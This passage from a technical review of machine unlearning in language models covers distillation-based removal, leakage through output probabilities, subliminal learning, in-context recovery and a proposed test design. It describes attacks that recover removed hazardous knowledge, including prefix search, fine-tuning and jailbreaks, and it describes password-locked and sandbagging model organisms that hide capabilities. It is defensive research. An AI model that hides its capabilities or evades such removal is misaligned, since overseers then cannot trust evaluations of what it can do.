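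Robustness and the compute required both rose with α. In the language world the relationship was roughly linear and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO matched the never-taught model while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the data. With α at 0.6, it also resisted relearning better than the other methods Lee and colleagues tested, including sharpness-aware minimisation, after both 40 and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

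The saving in compute is probably smaller than the saving in steps. In each distillation step the teacher also processes the text, which adds about a third to the compute of an ordinary training step if the two models are the same size. If the steps are otherwise alike, 60% to 80% of the steps takes 80% to 107% of the compute.

The critic of the filtering comparison also called UNDO's results underwhelming, because getting half the robustness of filtering takes around 30% of the compute needed for retraining. Lee and colleagues answered that the percentages could change a great deal in practice. They had expected distillation to need less compute, and suspected that they had not tuned it well or had trained their original models too briefly, which would understate the compute that retraining normally needs. Companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones would also need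 little extra compute to unlearn the teacher first.

### Where the advantage disappeared

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. For the forget set, they had another language model, Gemini Flash, write questions and answers based on the biology and cybersecurity texts that accompany *The WMDP Benchmark*. They measured forgetting with the benchmark's own questions. For each method, they tried several kinds of relearning data and reported the most successful attack. Some attacks shrank the weights by 5% before fine-tuning, which was especially effective against one of the rival defences.

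UNDO again slowed relearning in the unlearned models, but general knowledge, measured on MMLU, fell by 4.88 points on average. After accounting for that loss, UNDO had no clear lead over the other methods. It was among the best for biology and about level with the others for cybersecurity.

Lee and colleagues think they distilled on too little text. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Gemma had originally read. In the toy worlds, repairing a model after damage of α = 0.6 had taken about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. For Gemma, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used. With so little text, the model could recover only from light damage:

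| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore set α to 0.25, well below the 0.6 at which UNDO had outperformed the other methods in the toy worlds. The Gemma experiment shows that light damage and a short repair achieve little, but not how well heavy damage and a long repair would work. The shortage of text is a plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed it by distilling for longer. Lee and colleagues also lacked Gemma's original training data, so they used a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and machine-written conversations, which may have covered Gemma's abilities less well.

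### What a teacher's outputs give away

Distillation also failed to protect against relearning in one toy world, where Lee and colleagues made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into another small model. They point out that a model can stop showing an ability while its output probabilities still contain enough information for a student to reconstruct that ability.

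They describe a related problem with teachers that have not unlearned anything. Suppose a developer wants to hide the location of one of a company's two data centres and deletes every sentence that mentions it from the distillation text, leaving a harmless sentence about the other data centre. Where that sentence names the place, a teacher trained on both locations will give each a high probability, and the student learns both. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, a student did well on the forget set even though the distillation text contained none of it. The same procedure did keep Korean out of an English student, presumably because models rarely give Korean words a high probability in English sentences.

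#### Recovering random facts

Random facts again make the cleanest test. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) taught GPT-2 to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 classes chosen at random. They then trained student models on this teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest.

| Share of sequences used to train the student | Accuracy on the rest |
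|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. The students could only have got these answers from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to other sequences.

A simpler model shows how this can happen. The teacher computes a weighted sum of 1,000 input numbers and answers yes if the sum is positive. It can memorise random answers for up to about 2,000 inputs. Suppose it has memorised 1,500, and a student receives the exact sums for 1,200 of them. Each sum is a linear equation in the teacher's 1,000 weights, so the student can solve for all the weights. It then has a copy of the teacher and also gets the other 300 answers right. This works even if the student does not start from the same weights as the teacher. If the student received only yes or no for each input, it could not solve for the weights in this way.

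The amount that leaks depends on the temperature, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top answer, while a high one spreads it more evenly, so the small differences between unlikely answers count for more. GPT-2's students learned at a temperature of 20. In smaller networks, Behrens and Zdeborová found that deleting the lowest probabilities made students worse at the held-out facts, so passing on only the teacher's top few answers may reduce the leak.

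Sharing only a model's highest scores may not stop information from leaking. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined the raw scores of a model answering yes-or-no questions about pictures. A moderate number of the highest scores was enough to recover details of the picture that the question had not asked about and that had no effect on the answer.

Distillation doesn't always pass on much of what a teacher has memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them, or 0.9%. That study, in which a higher temperature reduced memorisation, counted memorised training examples. Behrens and Zdeborová instead asked for the most likely of a fixed set of answers, which takes much less information to get right.

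In the experiments with random facts, the teacher still answered correctly when asked about them. A teacher that has undergone unlearning does not, and its probabilities on other text may also have changed. The results therefore show that output probabilities can transmit facts absent from the training text, but not that they can still do so after the teacher has been trained to suppress those facts.

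### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others reported a stranger leak, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic set-up, in which a teacher model receives an instruction, for example to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats, although cats appear nowhere in the data. In the original experiments the effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

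The original explanation relies on the shared starting point. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how the outputs on the transfer text respond to small changes in the weights. The outputs of the two models then differ by about Jd. In the simplest case, a training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd, and

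d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A small training step therefore never moves the student's weights further from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer, whatever the transfer text is about. If the teacher's weights also produce a preference for cats, the student moves some way towards that preference too.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher, which is the situation this theory covers. UNDO does the same, and its teacher still has the suppressed knowledge in its weights. Imitating the teacher could pull a lightly damaged student back towards those weights. This may partly explain why UNDO needs a large α, but no experiment has tested it. One test would be to repair the same damaged model with a different teacher, such as one already produced by Unlearn-and-Distill,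 which behaves much like the unlearned model but has different weights. If the student then relearned the suppressed knowledge more slowly, the pull towards the original teacher's weights would be a likely cause.

#### Different starting weights give less protection than they seemed to

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require shared starting weights, so a fresh student is not necessarily safe from it. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data or both. They trained students on number sequences written by teachers with a favourite animal, then measured how much more likely these students became to name that animal than control students trained on neutral numbers.

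| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, though in one run with neither in common the gain was 61 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text instead of from numbers, the preference passed between different models in every condition, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. This result is more relevant to Unlearn-and-Distill, which also uses probabilities.

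Much of this leak went through the animals' names. The teacher ranked words related to its favourite animal among the ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the untrained model did, even in text unrelated to animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. A developer could take the same precaution with a list of secret names or places, though it would be much harder with a whole subject such as biology.

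All their students had been through some pretraining. Students taken 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step run acquired almost nothing from fully trained teachers, but those taken at step 4,000 or later acquired more. A student with random weights would therefore probably acquire little at first. But Unlearn-and-Distill trains its student for as long as the original model was trained, so the student may become receptive along the way.

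#### From preferences to skills

A preference for cats is very little information for a teacher model to pass to a student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations that shifts everything it writes in one direction. If distillation could transmit only such a vector, thousands of separate facts would be fairly unlikely to pass to the student.

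In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated skill. They generated a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, then trained a language model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples until it could predict the results. No other text could have taught it this skill. They had the teacher continue lists of words and answer general questions, and removed any output that contained digits or words from the task. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position in the remaining text.

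The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Before training, the model had almost never answered in the right format. A steering vector tuned for the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs but much worse on inputs outside the usual range (11% against the student's 29%), so the student had learned more than a single vector could supply. When the student learned from the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities, it picked up the format but none of the skill.

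Letter counting, which the student model could already partly do, transferred more easily. Training the student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%, and this time the written answers alone were enough.

Dubiński and colleagues come closest to testing whether restricted knowledge can pass through unrelated text, because their first skill was entirely new to the student. But their teachers could still perform both skills on request, and the students always started from the same base model.

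### Combinations that nobody has tested

No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether facts that a teacher has unlearned can reach a student in this way. The existing experiments vary either the teacher's restriction or the relation between teacher and student, so they leave several gaps:

| Teacher | Student's starting weights | Transfer text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Random | All the original training text | Slow relearning in most cases (Lee and colleagues) |
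| Unlearned | Damaged copy of the teacher | All the original training text | Slower relearning with more damage (Lee and colleagues) |
| Still shows the skill | Same base model | Unrelated text | Part of the skill passes (Dubiński and colleagues) |
| Still shows the preference | Different pretrained model | Unrelated text | The preference passes, often weakly (Tang and colleagues) |
| Unlearned | Random | Text without the forget set | Not tested |
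| Unlearned | Same base model, before it learned the facts | Text without the forget set | Not tested |
| Unlearned | Different pretrained model | Text without the forget set | Not tested |

Nor has anyone distilled a model whose developer had confined the knowledge to reserved weights and deleted them.

The student that starts from the same base model as the teacher is the best one to test first, because suppressed facts have the best chance of passing to it. This test also takes little extra work when the facts are invented and added by fine-tuning, since the base model is already available. In Kaleem's world, for example, one copy of the model would learn the birth cities and then unlearn them. A second copy, not trained on any text about these people, would then learn from the first copy's probabilities on text that mentions neither the people nor the cities.

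A third copy would learn from a teacher that was never trained on the cities. If the second copy then learned the cities faster than the third, the outputs of the second copy's teacher would have carried traces of the suppressed facts. Repeating the run with a teacher that still outputs the facts about the cities would provide a positive control.

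## Supplying or prompting the removed material in context

Besides fine-tuning or distilling a model, a user can try to recover removed knowledge through the prompt alone, because language models can learn facts and tasks from the text they are given (in-context learning).

The term "in-context recovery" is used both when a prompt elicits knowledge that is still in the weights, for example by showing the model a few answered questions, and when a prompt supplies the missing knowledge. Only elicitation shows that removal failed, because a model that was never taught the material can also use it when the prompt supplies it.

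Two studies give fairly clear examples of eliciting unlearned knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that putting filler text before a question brought back unlearned abilities. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising key words in the question recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as sampling from the model's output probabilities.

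Other cases are ambiguous. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a second language model coached an unlearned model through several rounds of dialogue on topics such as exception handling in programming. If the unlearned model improves, the coach may have helped it retrieve knowledge it still had, or may have taught it the subject again. Giving the same coaching to a model that was never taught the subject would help distinguish these explanations.

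### The ununlearning argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge a prompt supplies. They call this ununlearning, and their definition covers knowledge the model never learned as well as knowledge a developer removed.

Their example has six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs all six features for cats and zebras, so a user can describe a big striped cat in the prompt and ask questions about it. Removing the features too would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Similarly, a model that can help with school chemistry keeps some of the knowledge that a bomb-maker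 would need.

Even a model that was never taught about tigers, which is the best result unlearning could achieve, can reason about them after reading a description. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses also have to filter prompts and answers. They concede that filters have limits, partly because the harm in a request can depend on its context. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the filters out.

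The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it leaves out unlearning for privacy.

#### Isolated facts, rules and expertise

The argument is weakest for isolated facts. A model that has lost an invented person's birth city can't infer it from its remaining knowledge, so the prompt has to contain the city. A user who writes that prompt already knows the answer and gains nothing from the model.

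It is much stronger for rules. Lee and colleagues' never-taught arithmetic model had learned addition but not multiplication. If a user told a capable model with the same gap that 4 × 3 means 4 + 4 + 4, it could in principle work out any product of whole numbers. This only works if the model can follow the explanation, and the small models in artificial worlds often can't. The Behemoth model, for instance, probably memorised implied facts separately instead of deriving them. A small testbed may therefore understate how easily a larger model could rebuild a removed rule.

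A large body of expertise includes many facts that can't be derived from its rules. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning total about 150 million tokens, so a one-million-token prompt would hold less than 1% of that text. A search tool can avoid this limit by fetching only the passages a question requires. But the user still has to know what to ask, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with such a tool could search without the model. How much the model adds depends on how much work remains after the search finds the right passage.

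### Giving filtered models the relevant text

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers to write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory, that a non-expert would find hard, and that the abstract made trivial. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract.

The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

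This confirms the ununlearning argument for questions that a single passage answers. But the test mainly measures reading, since the questions were meant to be trivial given the abstract. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could use several papers to solve a problem that none of them answers, which is a harder question and more relevant to misuse.

Models protected by circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. This is an advantage for a developer worried about misuse, although no model withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. The failures are poor evidence of removal, however, because the filtered models could use the abstracts, and they are the closest thing in this experiment to models that were never taught the subject. A model that can't use the abstracts is probably blocking the subject, and its failure is little guide to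 what its weights contain.

The same behaviour can even be useful when the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could serve a filtered model to everyone but connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

### When examples restore nothing

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tried to elicit removed biology knowledge with answered questions. They used Llama 3 8B and Zephyr, and took the examples from the removed questions, from harmless questions on closely related topics, or from school and college biology exams. These are some of the results for Zephyr:

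| Unlearning method | Removed questions, no examples | Removed questions, after exam examples | Harmless questions, no examples | Harmless questions, after harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| RMU | 32% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| NPO | 25% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 27% | 67% | 25% |
| OrthoGrad | 31% | 29% | 36% | 25% |
| ELM | 27% | 56% | 28% | 93% |

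For every method except ELM, the examples restored none of the removed knowledge, but they also reduced accuracy on harmless questions to 25%, which is chance. The model unlearned with SimNPO had answered 67% of these correctly before it was given examples, so the examples seem to have stopped it from answering properly at all. The Llama models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO both scored exactly 24.67% on questions about the removed material after two of the three kinds of examples, as would happen if both always chose the same letter.

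A different attack shows that at least one of these null results was misleading. The attacker uses the model's weights to search for a text prefix that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. With such a prefix before the questions, the Llama model unlearned with OrthoGrad answered 62% of the questions about the removed material correctly, compared with 25% with examples in the prompt and 69% before unlearning. One prefix can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

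ELM trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in the removed subject. With Zephyr, putting exam questions in the prompt as examples raised accuracy on questions about the removed subject to 56%, while examples taken from those questions raised it only to 40%. The less closely related examples worked better, which suggests that the prompts drew out knowledge the model still had rather than teaching it. Some of the gain probably came from restoring the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since its score on harmless questions rose even more.

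Xu and colleagues found an even larger gap between prompting and retraining. After they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. Supplying five examples from the forget set in context raised accuracy to 0.01%, and paraphrased prompts and a jailbreak each raised it to 0.03%. Retraining on the forget set brought it back to 78.2%.

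This model was probably too badly damaged to use examples. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure had cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the prompts' failure to this kind of general collapse. Retraining on the forget set may also have retaught the model some of the material.

In both studies, the null results show that particular prompts failed on particular models. They would be better evidence of removal if the models could still answer questions about retained material when given the same examples.

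### Models that should use what they have forgotten

Some developers want a model to be able to use removed facts when a user supplies them. For example, a company may have to remove a customer's records from a model's weights, but the customer may later paste those records into a prompt and ask for help with them. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning often destroys this ability.

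Researchers used six unlearning methods to make Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B forget 5% of the TOFU questions, then asked about the missing facts with and without a passage containing the answer. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. All six methods made the models worse at using the passage. After RMU, Gemma scored zero and typically produced gibberish.

Their remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the usual loss:

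Loss = −λ₁ × (forget loss) + λ₂ × (retain loss) + λ₃ × (context divergence)

The context divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model's outputs and the original model's when both are given the question and the passage. The three coefficients weight the terms of the loss. The loss penalises the model both for recalling the fact without the passage and for failing to use it when the passage supplies it.

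| Model | Unlearning method | Score without the passage, before → after adding the term | Score with the passage, before → after adding the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
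| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

(UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones.) The extra term restored nearly all of the ability to use the passage. With NPO, it also made the models slightly better at answering without the passage, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

In one test, the passage listed an author's given name, middle name and surname separately, and the context-aware RMU model correctly combined them. Shumailov and colleagues describe the same effect, of which this is a small instance, but here the developer wants it to happen. The context-aware models did less well when the passages were long or contained conflicting statements, but still better than models trained without the extra term.

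Peng and colleagues compare their models with the original ones, which were taught about the authors. A never-taught model would be a better standard, because it would show how well a model can answer from the passage alone. Another useful test would measure how quickly the context-aware models relearn the removed facts, since the new term trains them on passages that contain those facts.

### A design that separates eliciting from supplying

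Researchers can use an artificial world to test both effects with the same questions. The design below is a proposal that no published study appears to have run in full.

Take Kaleem's world, in which a model forgets the birth cities of 48 invented people and guessing among the twelve cities gives 8%. The tester puts each question to the restricted model and a never-taught one under three conditions:

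1. The prompt contains only the question.
2. The prompt also gives the correct birth cities of other people in the forget set.
3. The prompt also states the birth city of the person in question.

Because the cities are random, other people's cities reveal nothing about the one in question. If the second prompt helps the restricted model but not the never-taught one, the extra answers must come from the weights. Some possible results, with invented scores, are:

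| Restricted model: question only / others' cities / city stated | Never-taught model: same conditions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8% / 8% / 95% | 8% / 8% / 95% | The prompts found no stored knowledge, and both models can use supplied facts |
| 8% / 50% / 95% | 8% / 8% / 95% | The examples elicited stored knowledge, so removal failed |
| 8% / 8% / 20% | 8% / 8% / 95% | Unlearning blocked the subject or damaged the model, so the failure of the examples means little |
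| 8% / 8% / 20% | 8% / 8% / 20% | Neither model can use the prompts, so the test needs a more capable model or a simpler format |
| 40% / 50% / 95% | 8% / 8% / 95% | The restriction fails an ordinary exam |

Even the first pattern doesn't prove removal. The trained student in the oracle-matching experiment might well produce it, and that student relearned quickly.

The tester should also ask the model about retained people after the same examples. If accuracy on them collapses, as it did on harmless questions in Diamant and colleagues' experiment, the tester can't learn anything about the removed facts from the second condition.

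A variation on the third condition is to state a false city in the prompt. A model that relies on the prompt will repeat that city. If the restricted model gives the true city more often than the never-taught model does, it must be drawing on its weights. This test could expose knowledge that the examples fail to elicit.

#### Using the design for rules

When the removed material is a rule, examples in the prompt can teach it as well as elicit it. Suppose the rule is an invented operation in which a ◇ b means 2a + b, the second prompt gives solved problems, and the third states the rule. A capable never-taught model may work out the rule from the solved problems, so the tester again needs to measure excess recovery, this time from examples instead of further training. If the examples raise the restricted model from 10% to 60% and the never-taught model from 10% to 40%, the excess is 20 points.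 The other 30 points are ordinary in-context learning and don't count against the restriction. As with relearning, testing both models on a new operation that neither has learned can show how much of the excess comes from a general skill.

The number of questions matters here. If two models score 60% and 40% on 48 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.24/48 + 0.24/48) = 0.10

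or 10 points, so a gap of 20 would be barely distinguishable from noise. With a rule, the tester can generate as many new problems as necessary. With isolated facts, the forget set has to be large enough from the start.

The prompts also need checking for accidental hints, especially if another model writes them. Diamant and colleagues dropped an automated attack called PAIR because its prompts contained such hints. In one case, the attacking model mentioned that a bacterium escapes vaccines by changing its surface proteins, just before a question about how it escapes vaccines. In an artificial world, a program can search every prompt for the removed answer, and the never-taught model's score will show whether subtler hints remain.

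## A test design that would give convincing evidence

Published studies have used most of the controls needed to test a claim that knowledge has been removed, but no single study has used them all. The experiment proposed below combines them, with example numbers. It can run on a few graphics cards, and its parts can also serve as a checklist for judging a published result.

### The world and the models

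Suppose the artificial world contains 50,000 invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer, a university and a favourite dish. Each attribute takes one of 100 equally likely values, each a single token. The model starts from scratch and learns every fact during pretraining, in several wordings, because Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn than pretrained ones.

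The experimenter picks two random groups of 2,000 people. The birthplaces of the first group are the forget set. No training text mentions the birthplaces of the second group, which later serve as new facts. The remaining 196,000 facts are the retain set. The model therefore has to store

198,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 1.3 million bits

or about a fifth of what nearly filled the 31-million-parameter model of Iofinova and Alistarh. A second version with about 230,000 people would show whether the result also holds in a crowded model.

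The test needs four kinds of model:

- The unrestricted model learns all 198,000 facts.
- The restricted model has been through the unlearning, filtering or localisation under test.
- The never-taught model trains without the 2,000 birthplaces. They make up only 1% of the facts, so leaving them out barely shortens its training.
- The positive control holds the birthplaces but hides them.

An unlearned model starts from the unrestricted one, so testing an unlearning method takes three training runs per repetition. If each run takes about a day on one graphics card, as it did for Iofinova and Alistarh, five repetitions take 15 days. The experimenter should also repeat the test with a larger model, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, and Shilov and colleagues found that localisation leaked less in them. Five repetitions with a model four times the size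 would take about 60 days on the same card if it needed the same number of passes through the data.

### A positive control with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, devised a way to build a model with a known hidden skill. They trained it to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model otherwise. Most of the other prompts contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact phrase. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning the model without the password.

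In programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code, fine-tuning on a single worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Birthplaces are also short answers, so a tester should plan for hundreds of examples.

Fine-tuning on one subject also usually unlocked the skill in others, even when each had its own password. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly raised performance, so training can partly unlock a model without supplying better answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of demonstrating them, also often worked. It failed when the locked model answered at random, so it is a poor choice for random facts.

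Most of these models were locked by fine-tuning, which might make the lock unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained models with 18 million parameters from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still not much.

The control for the birthplace world should therefore be locked from the start. For people in the forget set, sentences with the password give the true birthplace, and sentences without it give a birthplace drawn at random each time. The model should score close to 100% with the password, but without it the model can only guess and should score 1%, like the never-taught model. If an attack recovers nothing from the control, the tester can enter the password to find out whether the attack missed the facts or destroyed them.

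#### Harder controls

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be simpler than whatever hides knowledge in other models. They specially trained the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to bring out. They did not try to protect the models against jailbreaks, and they consider the models a poor test of prompting methods. They also did not try to imitate a developer who deliberately makes fine-tuning fail.

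Almost any training may also remove a lock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviours that researchers train into such test models. If a set of attacks opens only a weak lock, that does not show it can find well-hidden knowledge.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to a password-locked model so that a missing password changes the model's activations as well as its answers, on the assumption that this makes the skill harder to bring out. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses a similar lock as one of four kinds and trains five copies of each kind that requires training, for a total of 48 locked models across three base models.

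Two more controls suit an artificial world. One is an unrestricted model trained to imitate the never-taught model's outputs, as in the oracle-matching experiment. The other gives each group of 20 people its own password, which comes closer to Deeb and Roger's worry that a model might hide each fact separately.

### The same tests for every model

The tester divides the 2,000 removed birthplaces at random into 1,000 for retraining, 500 for choosing the attack settings and 500 for the final result. Every model then goes through the same five tests, each starting from a fresh copy:

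| Test | What the model gets | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The question alone, with other people's birthplaces, or with the answer stated | Accuracy on the final 500 |
| Held-out retraining | Fine-tuning on the 1,000 retraining birthplaces | Accuracy on the final 500 |
| Continued training | Fine-tuning on retained facts or on unrelated text | Accuracy on the final 500 |
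| Direct fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on all 2,000 removed birthplaces or, in another copy, on the 2,000 new ones | Training text needed to reach 90% accuracy |
| Distillation | Students learn from the model's output probabilities on text without the removed birthplaces | The students' accuracy on the final 500 |

For distillation, one student starts from random weights and another starts from the never-taught model with the same random seed as the teacher. The second student should pick up suppressed facts more easily. Students distilled from the never-taught model provide the baseline.

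Each fine-tuning attack needs a search over settings, for example six learning rates with full fine-tuning and six with LoRA. The tester searches separately for each model and picks the setting that does best on the 500 birthplaces reserved for this search. Direct fine-tuning uses all the removed facts, so its settings have to come from a spare training run. The tester also checks accuracy on retained facts before and after each attack, to detect a broken model.

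### How many right answers count as recovery

A model that knows none of the final 500 birthplaces should get about five right by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2

The probability of at least k right answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(500, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 500

which is 6.7% for nine, 3.1% for ten and 0.5% for twelve. By the usual 5% standard, ten right answers count as recovery. If the tester makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one passes that standard by luck is about 47%. Dividing 5% by 20 gives a stricter standard of 0.25%, which takes 13 right answers.

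These thresholds hold only if the tester doesn't use the final 500 to choose settings. If the tester tried 12 settings on the final 500 and reported the best, a model that knew nothing would reach ten right answers in about 32% of such tests, assuming each setting produced independent guesses.

A score of zero is also a warning sign, because luck alone produces it only 0.7% of the time.

#### Why "no difference found" is not enough

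A small test can easily miss recovery. On TOFU, researchers often report "forget quality", the p-value from comparing an unlearned model with one never taught the material, and treat a higher value as better forgetting. But p-values also tend to rise with fewer questions, because real differences become harder to detect.

Suppose a model has recovered 3% of the removed birthplaces and guesses the rest. On a test with 500 questions, it would almost always get at least ten right. On a test with 50 questions, it would need three right answers to show recovery by the same 5% standard, and it would fall short about two-thirds of the time.

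A claim of removal therefore needs an upper bound on how much the model could have recovered. The bound is the highest accuracy a at which a score as low as the observed one would still have a 5% chance. For five right answers out of 500, a is 2.1%. Some of those answers are guesses, so the share of facts recovered is at most

r = (a − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 1.1%

or about 22 of the 2,000 birthplaces. With only 50 questions, even a model that got none right could have recovered almost 5%.

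The developer should decide in advance how much recovery is acceptable. With a limit of 2%, the results for a single model mean:

| Right answers out of 500 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Recovery is below 2%, with 95% confidence (but investigate a zero) |
| 9 | Inconclusive |
| 10 or more | The attack has recovered some of the facts |

A limit of 0.5% would take about 1,700 final questions, even for a model that scored exactly at chance.

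The bound covers only the facts the attack recovered, and the model may store others. The positive control gives a rough correction for this. If the attack recovers 60% of the facts hidden in the control, a bound of 1.1% on recovered facts becomes a bound of 1.1 / 0.6, or about 1.8%, on stored facts. This assumes the restriction hides facts no better than the control does, so the tester should use the available control whose hidden facts are hardest to recover.

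### Why one trained model is not enough

More questions give a more precise score for one model, but they can't show whether the restriction would work as well on another model trained in the same way. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate two sources of variation. If a tester trains I models and runs the unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average score is

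variance = (1/I) × (training variance + unlearning variance / J)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between trained models and 2 points between unlearning runs on the same model. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model give a standard error of √(9 + 4/10), or 3.1 points. Two runs on each of five trained models give √((9 + 4/2)/5), or 1.5 points. Both designs produce ten unlearned models, but more unlearning runs can't bring the first design's standard error below 3 points.

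Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. One method, selective synaptic dampening, gives the same result every time it starts from the same model, so ten runs on one model would have shown no variation. But when the task was to forget a whole category, accuracy on that category had an average variance of 455 between trained models, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. They had corrected an error in the method's code without retuning its settings, which may have affected this figure. For another method, which relabels images at random, results varied more between unlearning runs than between trained models when the target was part of a larger category, so it is worth repeating both training and unlearning.

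Other studies also found large differences between seeds. In *SUPREME* (2026), which tests image classifiers, the two largest standard deviations in forget-set accuracy over ten seeds were 34 and 38 points, although the seed also determined which images to forget. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama language model on TOFU with five seeds, and the results of gradient ascent covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that differences between four seeds were small in the first few unlearning steps but grew steadily, so tests of stronger unlearning may need more seeds.

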